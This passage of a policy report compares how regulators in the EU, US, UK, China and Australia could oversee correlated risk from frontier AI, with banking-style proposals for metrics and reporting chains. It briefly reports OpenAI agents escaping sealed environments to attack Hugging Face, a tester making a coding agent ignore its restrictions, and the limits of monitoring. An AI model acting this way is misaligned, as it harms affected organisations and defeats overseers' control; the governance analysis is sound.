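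It leads to some odd results. Chelli and colleagues, whom they cite, found that GPT-3.5 invented facts in 40% of cases and GPT-4 in 29%. Because the newer model invents facts less often, they may not count as a systemic risk, even if they spread more widely as more people use and trust AI. A model can also lose its classification when better models appear, even though the same people still use it for the same tasks.

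The ten firms that screen files with one shared model show the problem for combined effects. They all miss the same files, and they would be worse off sharing an older model that missed 2% instead of 1%. The danger comes from sharing a model and is no greater when the model is advanced, so it probably falls outside the definition.

A lawyer could still argue that failing together is a particular risk of advanced models, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. But the Act requires each developer to assess its own model, and measuring similarity requires comparing models. A developer could test its rivals' public models for the same mistakes, though the Act does not clearly require it to.

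Hacker and colleagues think another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), handles systemic risk better. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess risks in four areas:

- illegal content
- fundamental rights
- elections, public debate and public security
- gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors

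The DSA does not limit these risks to the most advanced services or require an effect on the EU market. A platform with 50 million users therefore has the same duties whether it uses old technology or the latest AI.

The DSA better recognises different kinds of harm, but its main duties also fall on each company separately, so Facebook and TikTok each assess their own platform. Article 35 is more useful for combined effects because it requires an annual report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks across the large platforms. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have no clear equivalent. The AI Office's stocktaking could become one if the office repeated it every year and published the results.

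Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels of systemic risk to show what a broader approach would cover. The AI Office's powers are strongest when many organisations depend on one model. It can designate that model as posing systemic risk, partly because of its reach, and then require its developer to reduce the risk.

When several developers' models fail in the same way, the office can collect information from all the developers. But its corrective powers are poorly suited to this problem, because each developer may have tested its model properly and broken no rule. The Commission could warn them all, but it would have trouble explaining which one should withdraw its model.

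The remaining levels concern models built into platforms, public institutions or important services. For platforms, the AI Act generally presumes that an assessment under the DSA is enough, unless it misses a significant risk. Hacker and colleagues point out that this works only if platforms examine how AI and their recommendation systems amplify each other. National authorities will supervise many institutional uses, such as AI in policing or credit scoring, but assessing the effects on fundamental rights, one of the main safeguards, does not become compulsory until December 2027.

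A weakness of Hacker and colleagues' critique is its broad definition of systemic risk, which would include large-scale discrimination, invented facts and AI's contribution to climate change. These may all deserve regulation, but an office that had to watch everything might have little time for the connections between models. They partly answer this by suggesting that lawmakers could define systemic risk broadly but impose the strictest duties on a limited group of developers, for practical reasons such as cost. That seems sensible, but somebody would still have to choose which risks to study first.

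### The United States

The United States has no federal law comparable to the EU's AI Act. The federal government's main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, which tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI can share its findings, but it cannot require developers to submit models, and it cannot stop a release. The federal process under Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI is also voluntary, according to Biometric Update.

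Yet in June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days.

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) attributes the shutdown to export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. It adds that OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's demands excessive. Biometric Update reports that the Anthropic case also raised questions about the evidence behind the order and how anyone could review it.

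The shutdown shows that a government can take a frontier model offline without a law written for the purpose. It is less promising as a way to control combined effects, because the order covered two models from one company and could not affect other developers' work. In July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which Claims Journal describes as a rival to more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic.

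The shutdown also affected Anthropic's customers like a shared technical failure, because everyone who depended on the two models lost them at once. Some presumably moved to a competitor, which would have made that competitor's models a more important point of failure. Before giving such an order, an authority that oversaw the whole sector would want to know which hospitals, banks and power companies it would affect, but no one regularly collects that information.

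President Trump created a body with a wider remit, the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton will lead the force, which will consult consumers, AI companies, religious organisations and critical infrastructure operators, among others. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff.

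The Force has 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role in overseeing it. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the Force will also review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and recommend better ways to respond. That review could lead to a single place for incident reports, which would help the government notice when several developers had the same problem.

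But the Force coordinates other agencies, and Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the government is not presenting it as a conventional regulator. Nobody has announced that it can compel a developer to do anything. It also has to keep the United States ahead in AI. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", and an official who believes this will find it harder to recommend even a useful delay.

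On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate AI cases within the department, keep investigations from interfering with one another and act as the department's main contact with the Force. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met six companies that had signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

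The FTC, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has more legal power than CAISI or the Force. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer questions even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to study partnerships between AI developers and large cloud companies, sending orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

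That study looked at connections between firms, as an overseer of combined effects would have to do. The FTC could send every frontier developer the same questions about its testers, data suppliers and major customers. Its enforcement powers are less suitable, because they generally require a company to have acted unfairly, deceptively or anticompetitively. If ten banks honestly choose the same accurate model and it fails them all, the FTC may have nobody to take action against.

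### The American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The largest of these developers must publish their safety frameworks and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Few other laws require developers to report regularly to a public authority about internal deployment.

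The office also receives reports of serious incidents, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymized annual summary of them. These summaries could become a small part of an overall view. However, most categories of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might not count. The law also defines catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident, which excludes harm that builds up over many incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue.

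New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office to assess these developers and publish annual reports. If both states' offices count incidents the same way, readers could compare their figures, but the reports would overlap because they cover largely the same companies.

Since January 2026, Illinois's Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups. This would not necessarily help the applicants in Kim and colleagues' simulation who got no interview anywhere, because they could be people of every race, sex and age whose résumés the models happened to misjudge. Every employer could reject them and still comply with the law.

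The federal government may also oppose the state laws. The Justice Department's new task force takes over the work of a group that the attorney general set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. If those challenges succeed before Congress passes a replacement, the United States will lose some of its few compulsory reports.

### Britain, China and Australia

The UK AI Security Institute probably knows more about the capabilities of frontier models than most regulators. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on tests of more than 30 models. But no statute establishes the institute or gives it powers over companies. A developer can refuse to share a model, and the institute cannot delay a release even if it finds something alarming. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

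China has compulsory rules and, on paper, an unusually useful source of information. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, companies that offer services capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model can usually register the app instead of going through the full process, but the app must display the model's name and filing number.

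These records could show which Chinese services depend on the same model. Elsewhere, this is the largest gap in knowledge. If the regulator found a dangerous fault in one model, it could look up many of the affected apps and order their operators to fix the problem or suspend the service. But officials designed the system largely to control content, and finding weaknesses that different models share would take separate work. The 2023 measures also exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, so the records reveal little about internal deployment.

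Australia plans to create a regulator specifically for frontier AI. According to Piper Alderman, the government announced on 10 November that companies would have to secure their models throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and follow new standards as technology changes. The Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

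The government has not yet published a draft law, a start date, the size of the penalties or a test for which companies count as frontier developers. The plan would fill some of the gaps that the Medicare breach exposed, because it covers models still in development and requires incident reports. But all six duties apply to individual companies. Drafters could easily add a seventh that requires the regulator to look for patterns across the reports it receives.

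### Overlap and gaps

Several authorities can watch the same model while nobody watches how models affect one another. The European Commission has questioned OpenAI about its agents' attacks, the FTC has an inquiry into the industry, and Virkkunen says several US states are investigating too. Because of this overlap, OpenAI may have to answer similar questions many times, but one authority may also notice what another missed.

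Overlap works particularly well when authorities cover different parts of a supply chain. An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. National authorities and the AI Office will enforce it against the systems' makers. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the same day, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of apps that make such images. Together, the two laws reach the makers, app stores and search engines that contribute to the harm.

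This was possible because the harm was easy to define and the Commission knew where to look. With monoculture or accumulation, investigators first have to discover that a problem exists. Six regulators could each confirm that a different model meets its safety standards, and none would learn that all six models fail on the same patients. Hiring more inspectors would not solve this unless somebody also compared results across models.

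Federico Fusco, a researcher at Alfaisal University, found a similar patchwork in a November 2026 paper comparing the United States, the EU and Saudi Arabia. According to Biometric Update, he sees all three developing ways to prevent harm before a dangerous model spreads, but these differ in scope, legal force and enforcement. He proposes that developers confidentially notify a regulator when a model has serious hacking capabilities and people could foreseeably be exposed to them. The developer would then assess and reduce the risk, and limit who could use the most dangerous capabilities.

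The proposal has an advantage over a compute threshold because exposure depends on the world around the model. The same hacking skill is more dangerous if thousands of hospitals run the same vulnerable software. Fusco would also have regulators reconsider a model after it is updated or its safeguards fail. But each confidential notice still concerns one model, and regulators in different countries would not have an overall view unless they could share their notices.

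The table applies the three tests to each authority as things stand in December 2026.

| Authority | Can it see the whole? | Can it compel information? | Can it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office and Commission | Partly; they track capabilities, incidents and research automation | Yes, from developers of general-purpose models | Yes, on one developer's models at a time |
| CAISI (US) | Only capabilities of models it can test | No | No |
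| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Not yet; first report due around February 2027 | No power announced | Only through other agencies |
| US export controls | No | Limited to controlled technology | Yes, as with Anthropic in June 2026 |
| FTC (US) | Potentially, through studies of many firms | Yes | Yes, against unlawful business conduct |
| California and New York | Partly; mainly incidents and large developers' risk assessments | Yes, from large developers; New York from January 2027 | Mainly through fines |
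| UK AI Security Institute | Capabilities of many leading models | No | No |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Public services in China and many of the models behind them | Yes | Yes, it can have services corrected or suspended |
| Australia's planned regulator | Potentially, through incident reports | Planned | Planned, through penalties |

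## Could AI be supervised as a sector, as banking is?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors examined one institution at a time, much as AI regulators do now. They checked that each bank had enough capital, the funding from its owners that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The crisis persuaded them that banks that look sound individually can still fail together, because a step that protects one bank may harm others.

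Suppose ten banks each own $100 billion of the same bonds, funded by $5 billion of capital and $95 billion of debt, and the rules require capital of at least 5% of assets. Each bank then loses $1 billion. Its remaining $4 billion of capital is enough for only $80 billion of bonds, so it decides to sell $19 billion and repay some debt. One bank could do this without moving the market, but when all ten start selling, the price might fall by 2%, costing each bank about another $2 billion. Its remaining $2 billion of capital is enough for only $40 billion of bonds, so it must now sell about $57 billion instead of $19 billion, and the price falls again.

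A supervisor inspecting any one of these banks would have approved of its decision to sell. This is microprudential supervision, which looks after the soundness of each institution. Macroprudential supervision addresses risks that build up across all of them.

Hidden connections between firms can also turn one failure into many. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the insurer AIG. By 2008, AIG had ties throughout the financial system that even its trading partners mostly could not see. When it got into difficulty, those partners rushed to close their positions.

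### What supervisors added after 2008

A counter-cyclical buffer is extra capital that banks build up while lending is growing unusually fast and can use when the boom ends. If one percentage point of the 5% requirement in the example had been such a buffer, the supervisor could have released it after the first loss. Each bank would then have needed only 4%, which it still had, and none would have had to sell.

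The usual guide to the size of the buffer is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's private debt as a share of its yearly output and the long-run trend of that share. Under Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, the suggested buffer rises from zero at a gap of 2 percentage points to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10. (Risk weighting counts a risky loan more heavily than a safe bond.) A gap of 6 points would suggest a buffer of 1.25%, but national authorities make the final decision.

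Supervisors also apply stricter rules to systemically important institutions, whose failure would endanger the rest of the system. In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council brings the main financial regulators together to look for risks that none of them covers alone. It can designate a company that is not a bank, such as an insurer, for supervision by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

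In a stress test, the Federal Reserve estimates whether each large bank would have enough capital to survive an imaginary recession. Every bank faces the same scenario, so the results also show which banks would lose money at the same time.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies set up after the crisis, coordinates this work internationally. It brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, but its decisions are not legally binding (FSB, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2026). It relies on monitoring, peer review and publicity, with mixed success. In October 2025, it reported that countries had still not carried out all the agreed reforms fully, consistently and on time (FSB, 2025).

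### A version for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system for AI similar to banking supervision. It would begin with internal deployment, partly because developers often use their most capable models before anyone else can, and partly because few laws cover that use. The paper offers a design but no experiments to test it.

The first half of the design is a reporting chain, which Mehta adapts from a proposal by the Federation of American Scientists. It has three roles:

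- A finder discovers a problem. Finders can be a developer's own evaluators, hired testers, independent researchers or government testers.
- A coordinator in government receives the report, judges how urgent it is and compares it with reports from other developers.
- A defender group, independent of the developer concerned, takes charge of the response. There would be one group each for hacking, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models.

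For example, a hired tester might discover a way to make a company's coding agent ignore its restrictions. The tester's report would describe where the company uses the agent, how the trick works and what security is in place. The coordinator would send the report to the hacking group, which would already have a plan for this, such as cutting the agent off from the network. In an extreme case, the group would alert the US National Security Council.

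Companies now receive reports like this about their own models. The coordinator would compare these reports across companies. If the same trick worked on two developers' systems within a set period, the coordinator would treat it as a sign of correlated risk. It would also track what developers have in common, including base models, training data, cloud providers, test suites, outside tools and staff who move between them. This could catch patterns like the trouble that three developers had in tests involving Irregular.

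Mehta suggests that in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, could receive the reports and CAISI could assess them. Neither has the power to demand them, so the scheme would start as a voluntary pilot and perhaps become law later. The EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute could do the same in their jurisdictions, using a shared reporting format.

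The second half of the design adapts six bank rules. The most important is the capital requirement, which would be replaced by more testing and tighter controls for riskier models. Developers whose failure would affect the whole sector would be classed as "Systemically Important AI Institutions" and face the strictest rules. Developers would also publish data on compute, safety tests and incidents, and prepare shutdown plans like the "living wills" that set out how to close a failing bank. The other two rules would tighten controls when progress speeds up and place technical experts inside the regulator.

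### The three metrics

Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the compute used to train the model. A is its autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous system yet seen in the sector. R is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect, scaled so that the most widely deployed model scores 1.

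A powerful model in a sealed environment would score close to zero because its reach is close to zero. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were also supposed to be in sealed environments. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value of R for highly capable models and would have the coordinator recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly people have tested the model by attacking it:

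CRTH = Σ h × ι × α

The formula adds up the weighted hours of every group of testers. For each group, h is the number of hours, ι (iota) is a weight for independence and α is a weight for access. The paper's placeholder access weights are 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can fine-tune it, 0.4 for those with a generous allowance of queries and 0.2 for those who can only use it as a customer would.

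The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistently a model follows its safety rules when testers try to trick it, give it long tasks or put it in unfamiliar situations. The paper describes what should go into the score but gives no formula for combining these components.

### One model, three scores

The paper's appendix applies the metrics to Model X, a hypothetical agent that about 400 researchers use at a systemically important developer. Model X took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Its autonomy is 0.70 because it has broad access to tools and can work on long tasks but cannot release code by itself. It can write to a pipeline that feeds code into the company's products, which raises its reach to 0.15.

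ECAR = 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

Both factors are uncertain. Autonomy could be as high as 0.85, because the developer has only partly disclosed which tools the agent can use, and reach could be as high as 0.25. The regulator uses the upper values:

ECAR = 3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25

The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25, so the uncertainty moves Model X into it. This gives developers a reason to disclose more. In this example, disclosing the agent's tools would not have been enough, because even if everyone knew that autonomy was exactly 0.70, the upper value for reach would still put the score at 5.25 × 10^25. The developer would also have to show that the agent's reach was smaller than the regulator feared.

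Three groups have tested the model:

| Testers | Hours | Independence (ι) | Access (α) | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team, with access to internals | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team, able to fine-tune | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute, with extra queries | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Model X falls short of the 1,000 weighted hours that models in the strictest tier need. It also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the minimum of 0.75, because it becomes less reliable on long tasks. The developer must restrict where the agent can write, suspend its access to the code pipeline until an independent audit, and stop adding users or tools. An independent team must also evaluate the model before the coordinator reconsiders its tier. Mehta stresses that these thresholds are illustrative.

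The weights for testing favour insiders. If in-house testers have an independence weight of 0.5, 1,000 of their hours with full access count as 500, while 1,000 hours from fully independent testers who can only use the model as customers count as 200. One reason to give more weight to access is that testers who can examine a model's internals may find problems that others cannot. But the developer decides how much access outsiders get, so it can make their work count for less. With full access, the independent testers' 1,000 hours would count in full.

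A developer could also reach the minimum without outside testers. At the example's independence weight of 0.3, its own team would need about 3,300 hours, or roughly two people working full time for a year, which a frontier company could easily afford. Mehta would discount hours that repeat earlier tests, which would help. But requiring some of the hours to come from independent testers would be harder to get around.

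### Measuring a surge

The Capability Surge Index is the proposal's equivalent of the credit-to-GDP gap. It tracks how fast total ECAR is rising across the systemically important developers. It also reflects which models cross preset danger thresholds and how quickly scores on standard tests for agents are improving. Mehta gives no formula for combining these three measures.

Controls on all the designated developers would tighten when the index rises quickly and could relax when progress slows. The coordinator could depart from the index but would have to explain its decision publicly. Because everyone's controls would tighten together, a developer would lose less ground to its rivals than if it voluntarily adopted stricter controls alone.

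However, total ECAR can stay the same while the sector becomes much more dangerous, because the index measures autonomy and reach relative to the sector's leading system. If every developer's agents, including the leader's, became twice as autonomous and reached twice as many users in a year, each developer's A and R would stay the same. Total ECAR would not change unless compute had grown. The test scores and danger thresholds might reveal some of the added danger, but measuring autonomy and reach on a fixed scale would be a simpler solution, at least for the index.

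### Seven ways it could fail

Mehta lists seven ways the system could fail and suggests remedies for each.

| Failure | How it could happen | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | Companies lobby the regulator and hire its officials | Waiting periods before officials can join developers; disclosure of private meetings; in-house experts |
| Abuse by the state | Officials use safety reports for surveillance, demand back doors or punish developers they dislike | Legal limits on the use of data; minimal data collection; an oversight board; court review; expiry dates |
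| Protection for large developers | Only they can afford to comply | Lighter duties for small developers; free compliance tools; grants |
| Gaps between countries | Some countries become havens from regulation | Shared minimum standards; mutual recognition; export controls |
| Lost or hidden research | Strict rules slow useful work or drive it underground | Cost-benefit reviews; rules only for frontier projects and major compute providers |
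| Perverse timing | Developers rush to reach a milestone before controls tighten, or hide their progress | Gradual and predictable changes; audits; penalties for false reports |
| Gaming the metrics | Developers improve their scores without reducing the risk | Standard scoring tables; publication of both the developer's score and the standard one; outside audits |

Banks have shown how the last of these works. Many calculate their own risk-weighted assets, and a lower figure means they need less capital. The latest Basel rules therefore require a bank's figure to be at least 72.5% of what a standard method would give. If the standard method gives $100 billion, a bank whose own model gives $60 billion must count $72.5 billion. The standard scoring tables for ECAR would serve the same purpose, but people would first have to agree on how to score autonomy and reach.

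Some of the remedies conflict. Mehta wants thresholds to move, so that developers can't plan their releases around them, but also wants the changes to be predictable, so that developers don't rush to act before they take effect. Publishing each developer's scores would make false reports easier to spot, but it could push close rivals to take more risks, as in some of the race models. The coordinator could avoid this by publishing only the sector's total.

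### Where the comparison with banking breaks down

Bank capital is money that can absorb losses. If a bank with $5 billion of capital loses $4 billion, its owners bear the loss and its depositors are safe. Testing can make an AI accident less likely, but the 588 weighted hours of testing would not pay for any repairs if Model X damaged a hospital's computers. Central banks can also lend to a bank in trouble, whereas Mehta acknowledges that no equivalent rescue exists for a misbehaving AI system that has spread.

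The restrictions on Model X are more useful than the comparison with capital suggests. An agent that cannot write to the code pipeline can do less damage through it, however badly it behaves. The closest equivalents in banking are concentration limits, which restrict how much a bank can have at stake with one borrower, and circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. Those tools might be a better starting point for an AI regulator than capital.

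Adding up scores for individual models may also miss the combined effects that the system is meant to control. Suppose two developers each have a model with an ECAR of 3 × 10^25. The total is 6 × 10^25 whether the two systems have nothing in common or share a cloud provider, a base model and most of their customers. In the second case, one fault could disable both. To address this, Mehta proposes that the coordinator search for correlated reports. But the ECAR formula does not include those correlations, and Mehta concedes that nobody yet has the data to measure such connections well.

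A regulator might also examine how dependent users are on AI and how easily they could switch to something else. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, argues that these are among the important questions when AI becomes infrastructure. He does not test this idea or turn it into a measure. Even so, a count of the hospitals that could not replace a model within a week would probably be more useful than a more precise ECAR.

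Banking supervisors can also learn from the past, because economists have compared credit booms and banking crises across many countries and decades and can check how often a large credit gap came before a crisis. AI has no comparable record, and nobody knows whether the right minimum is 1,000 weighted hours or 100,000. Mehta proposes exercises in which one team stages an attack, such as the theft of a model, and another responds. These would show whether reports arrive quickly and people follow the plans, but not how much testing prevents a disaster.

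Stress tests may transfer from banking to AI more easily because they do not require a history of disasters. A regulator could ask every hospital, bank and power company in a region what it would do if the most popular model went offline for 18 days, as Anthropic's two models did in June 2026. The answers would be imperfect, but they would show how many organisations planned to switch to the same replacement.

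Designation is easy to reverse. The Financial Stability Oversight Council designated four nonbank companies, AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife, in 2013 and 2014. MetLife won a court challenge in 2016, and the council had released the other three by the end of 2018. Some of the companies had changed by then, and GE Capital had sold much of its business, so the releases were partly the policy working as intended. But the council made designation easier in 2023, then proposed reversing part of that change in March 2026. Mehta cites this as evidence that even established systems depend on politics. A frontier AI developer facing strict controls could wait for a friendlier government.

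Mehta also considers the objection that ratios and tiers would make guesses look like measurements and give false assurance. He replies that the metrics are a way to start collecting data, and that a pilot should test and correct them. This is a reasonable argument for a pilot, but a weaker one for letting a developer loosen its controls because a score has improved.

### If monitoring cannot stop the worst cases

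Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about monitoring. They work at the Federal Reserve, but the paper is preliminary and represents only their own views. They start with a formula that banks use for loan losses and adapt it to a single AI agent:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × number of things affected

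When many agents share a model, they can all fail at once even if the average harm is unchanged, as with the ten firms that screened files. Adding up expected harm across the agents misses this danger.

Nagaraj and Lee therefore study the worst outcomes. In their model, adding any number of agents does not reduce the risk from a shared fault. Dividing the agents into separate groups affects how far problems spread between them, but the shared risk remains unless someone prevents the fault or removes the common dependence.

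They also argue that monitoring cannot reduce the probability of an irreversible disaster. As a simplified illustration, suppose that such disasters happen at a constant rate of 2% a year. The probability of at least one within ten years is:

1 − exp(−0.02 × 10) ≈ 18%

Better alarms do not change this figure if the damage is complete before anyone can respond. Cutting the rate to 1% lowers the figure to about 10%. Regulators would cut the rate by changing the system in advance, for instance by removing an agent's ability to take the dangerous action or by limiting how many firms depend on one model.

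This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a reviewer cannot intercept an irreversible action. The second, which Nagaraj and Lee call commit-exogeneity, is that nothing the monitors do while the system is running affects when such actions happen. Together, these assumptions almost directly imply that monitoring is useless against irreversible harm. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and it describes fitting the model to real data as the main open problem.

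The assumptions will hold only for some actions. Nobody can recall stolen medical records once a thief has published them, but a bank can hold a large payment for an hour while somebody checks it, and monitoring works during that hour. Building in the delay is itself a structural change, so it may be best to make as many actions as possible reversible before relying on people to watch for mistakes.

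The model also explains why shared systems attract attackers. Suppose it costs a criminal $2 million to find a flaw in an AI system, and the criminal can then steal $500,000 from each firm that uses it. The attack loses money if only one firm uses the system, but earns $3 million if ten do. Each firm's precautions partly protect the others, so firms acting alone spend too little on prevention. Nagaraj and Lee take this as an argument for regulation.

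Following their advice to limit dependence on any single model might still leave much shared risk, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found. Using models from several companies should help more against problems that affect one supplier at a time, such as a stolen password or a failed data centre.

Mehta's system combines monitoring, through its reporting chain, with structural prevention, through restrictions on where an agent can write. But none of its three metrics sets a limit on how many firms may depend on the same model, which is the change Nagaraj and Lee consider most important. To set such a limit, a regulator would still have to know which firms use which models, so their argument leaves a large role for monitoring before anything goes wrong.

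### What financial authorities already do about AI

Financial authorities have studied AI as a source of systemic risk in more detail than most AI regulators have. The report by Cecchetti and colleagues comes from the scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks across the financial system. It lists 11 existing features of AI and identifies which could worsen five familiar sources of financial trouble, such as excessive borrowing and shared exposures. The difficulty of monitoring AI could worsen all five. Concentration among a few providers and the similarity of models could each worsen four.

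The authors map possible problems based on their own judgement and do not estimate how large any of them is. They conclude that regulators' existing tools are mostly adequate but need adjustment. They suggest, for example, revising capital and liquidity requirements, improving circuit breakers, labelling financial products that use AI, and making AI providers bear some of the risk.

Most of those changes would apply to banks and markets. Cecchetti and colleagues note that regulating AI providers is outside the remit of the EU's macroprudential authorities, because the providers are not financial institutions and most are based outside the EU. Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, lets financial supervisors oversee technology suppliers they designate as critical to finance. That could bring some large cloud companies under supervision, but only for the services they provide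 to financial firms.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has also reached the limits of its mandate. On 31 August 2026 it published a letter from its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. According to the FSB's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026), his most immediate concern was that frontier models could make cyberattacks more dangerous. He asked governments to make supporting the safe release of models a priority. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* adds that many countries still have no rules for deploying advanced models.

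Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that Bailey also asked financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". This request is macroprudential because no firm can plan properly for such disruption without knowing what the others depend on. The FSB said it was considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise".

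The Financial Stability Board's most detailed work on AI so far concerns individual firms. In October 2026 it published 12 recommended practices for financial institutions, which PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) summarises. These include making boards responsible for how their firms use AI and assessing the risks of each use from the start. Firms should also decide in advance when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). Banks could follow all 12 practices and still all choose the same model.

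Part of the difficulty is a lack of data. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that the FSB found authorities at an "early stage" of monitoring AI, with little data on how much their firms depend on outside suppliers. Bank supervisors lack this data even though they can demand records from the firms they regulate. An AI regulator without those powers would probably find it harder to collect.

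Financial authorities know much more about the money behind AI. CNA's *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (2026) describes a November Federal Reserve report in which 87% of respondents named AI as a risk to financial stability, up from 50% in May. The Federal Reserve found that companies had issued $680 billion of debt for data centres and other advanced computing by October 2026, five times the total for all of 2023. Large technology companies also guarantee some of smaller firms' borrowing, so their losses in a downturn could be much greater than their accounts suggest.

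This is macroprudential supervision applied to AI, and it provides some of the information on compute and spending needed for an overall view. But the Federal Reserve collects that information to protect lenders and markets. A central bank that noticed one company borrowing enough for an enormous training run would ask whether the company could repay the debt, but would have no particular reason to ask what the model might do. If a fault in a shared model stopped payments at twenty banks, financial authorities would have a duty to respond and the powers to do so, but they would have neither if the same fault shut down twenty hospitals, unless the damage spread to finance.

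## Could the developers coordinate themselves?

No public authority has a duty to oversee the AI sector as a whole, so the developers could try to do it together. They have agreed to exchange some warnings, two of them have let outside evaluators in, and three are planning a joint standards body. But as of early December 2026, none of these arrangements allows anyone to demand information from an unwilling developer or to stop a release.

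### What they have agreed so far

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to develop common safety practices, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to misuse them and capabilities that could cause serious harm. This could help with a fault that several models share, because the first developer to find it can warn the others. But each member decides what to pass on. The Chinese developers are outside the Forum, though TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* names xAI as the only major frontier lab that hasn't joined.

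Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The second step would do the most to reduce racing, since developers that slowed down together would keep their relative positions. Developers have announced no such agreement, and each pause in 2026 was a single company's decision.

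On 29 September six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, so the accord covers more of the industry than the standards body is likely to at first. Each company promises internal controls and an outside auditor or evaluator. In *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the rules, Tam notes that bills in Congress would make audits and incident reports compulsory, but that none has become law.

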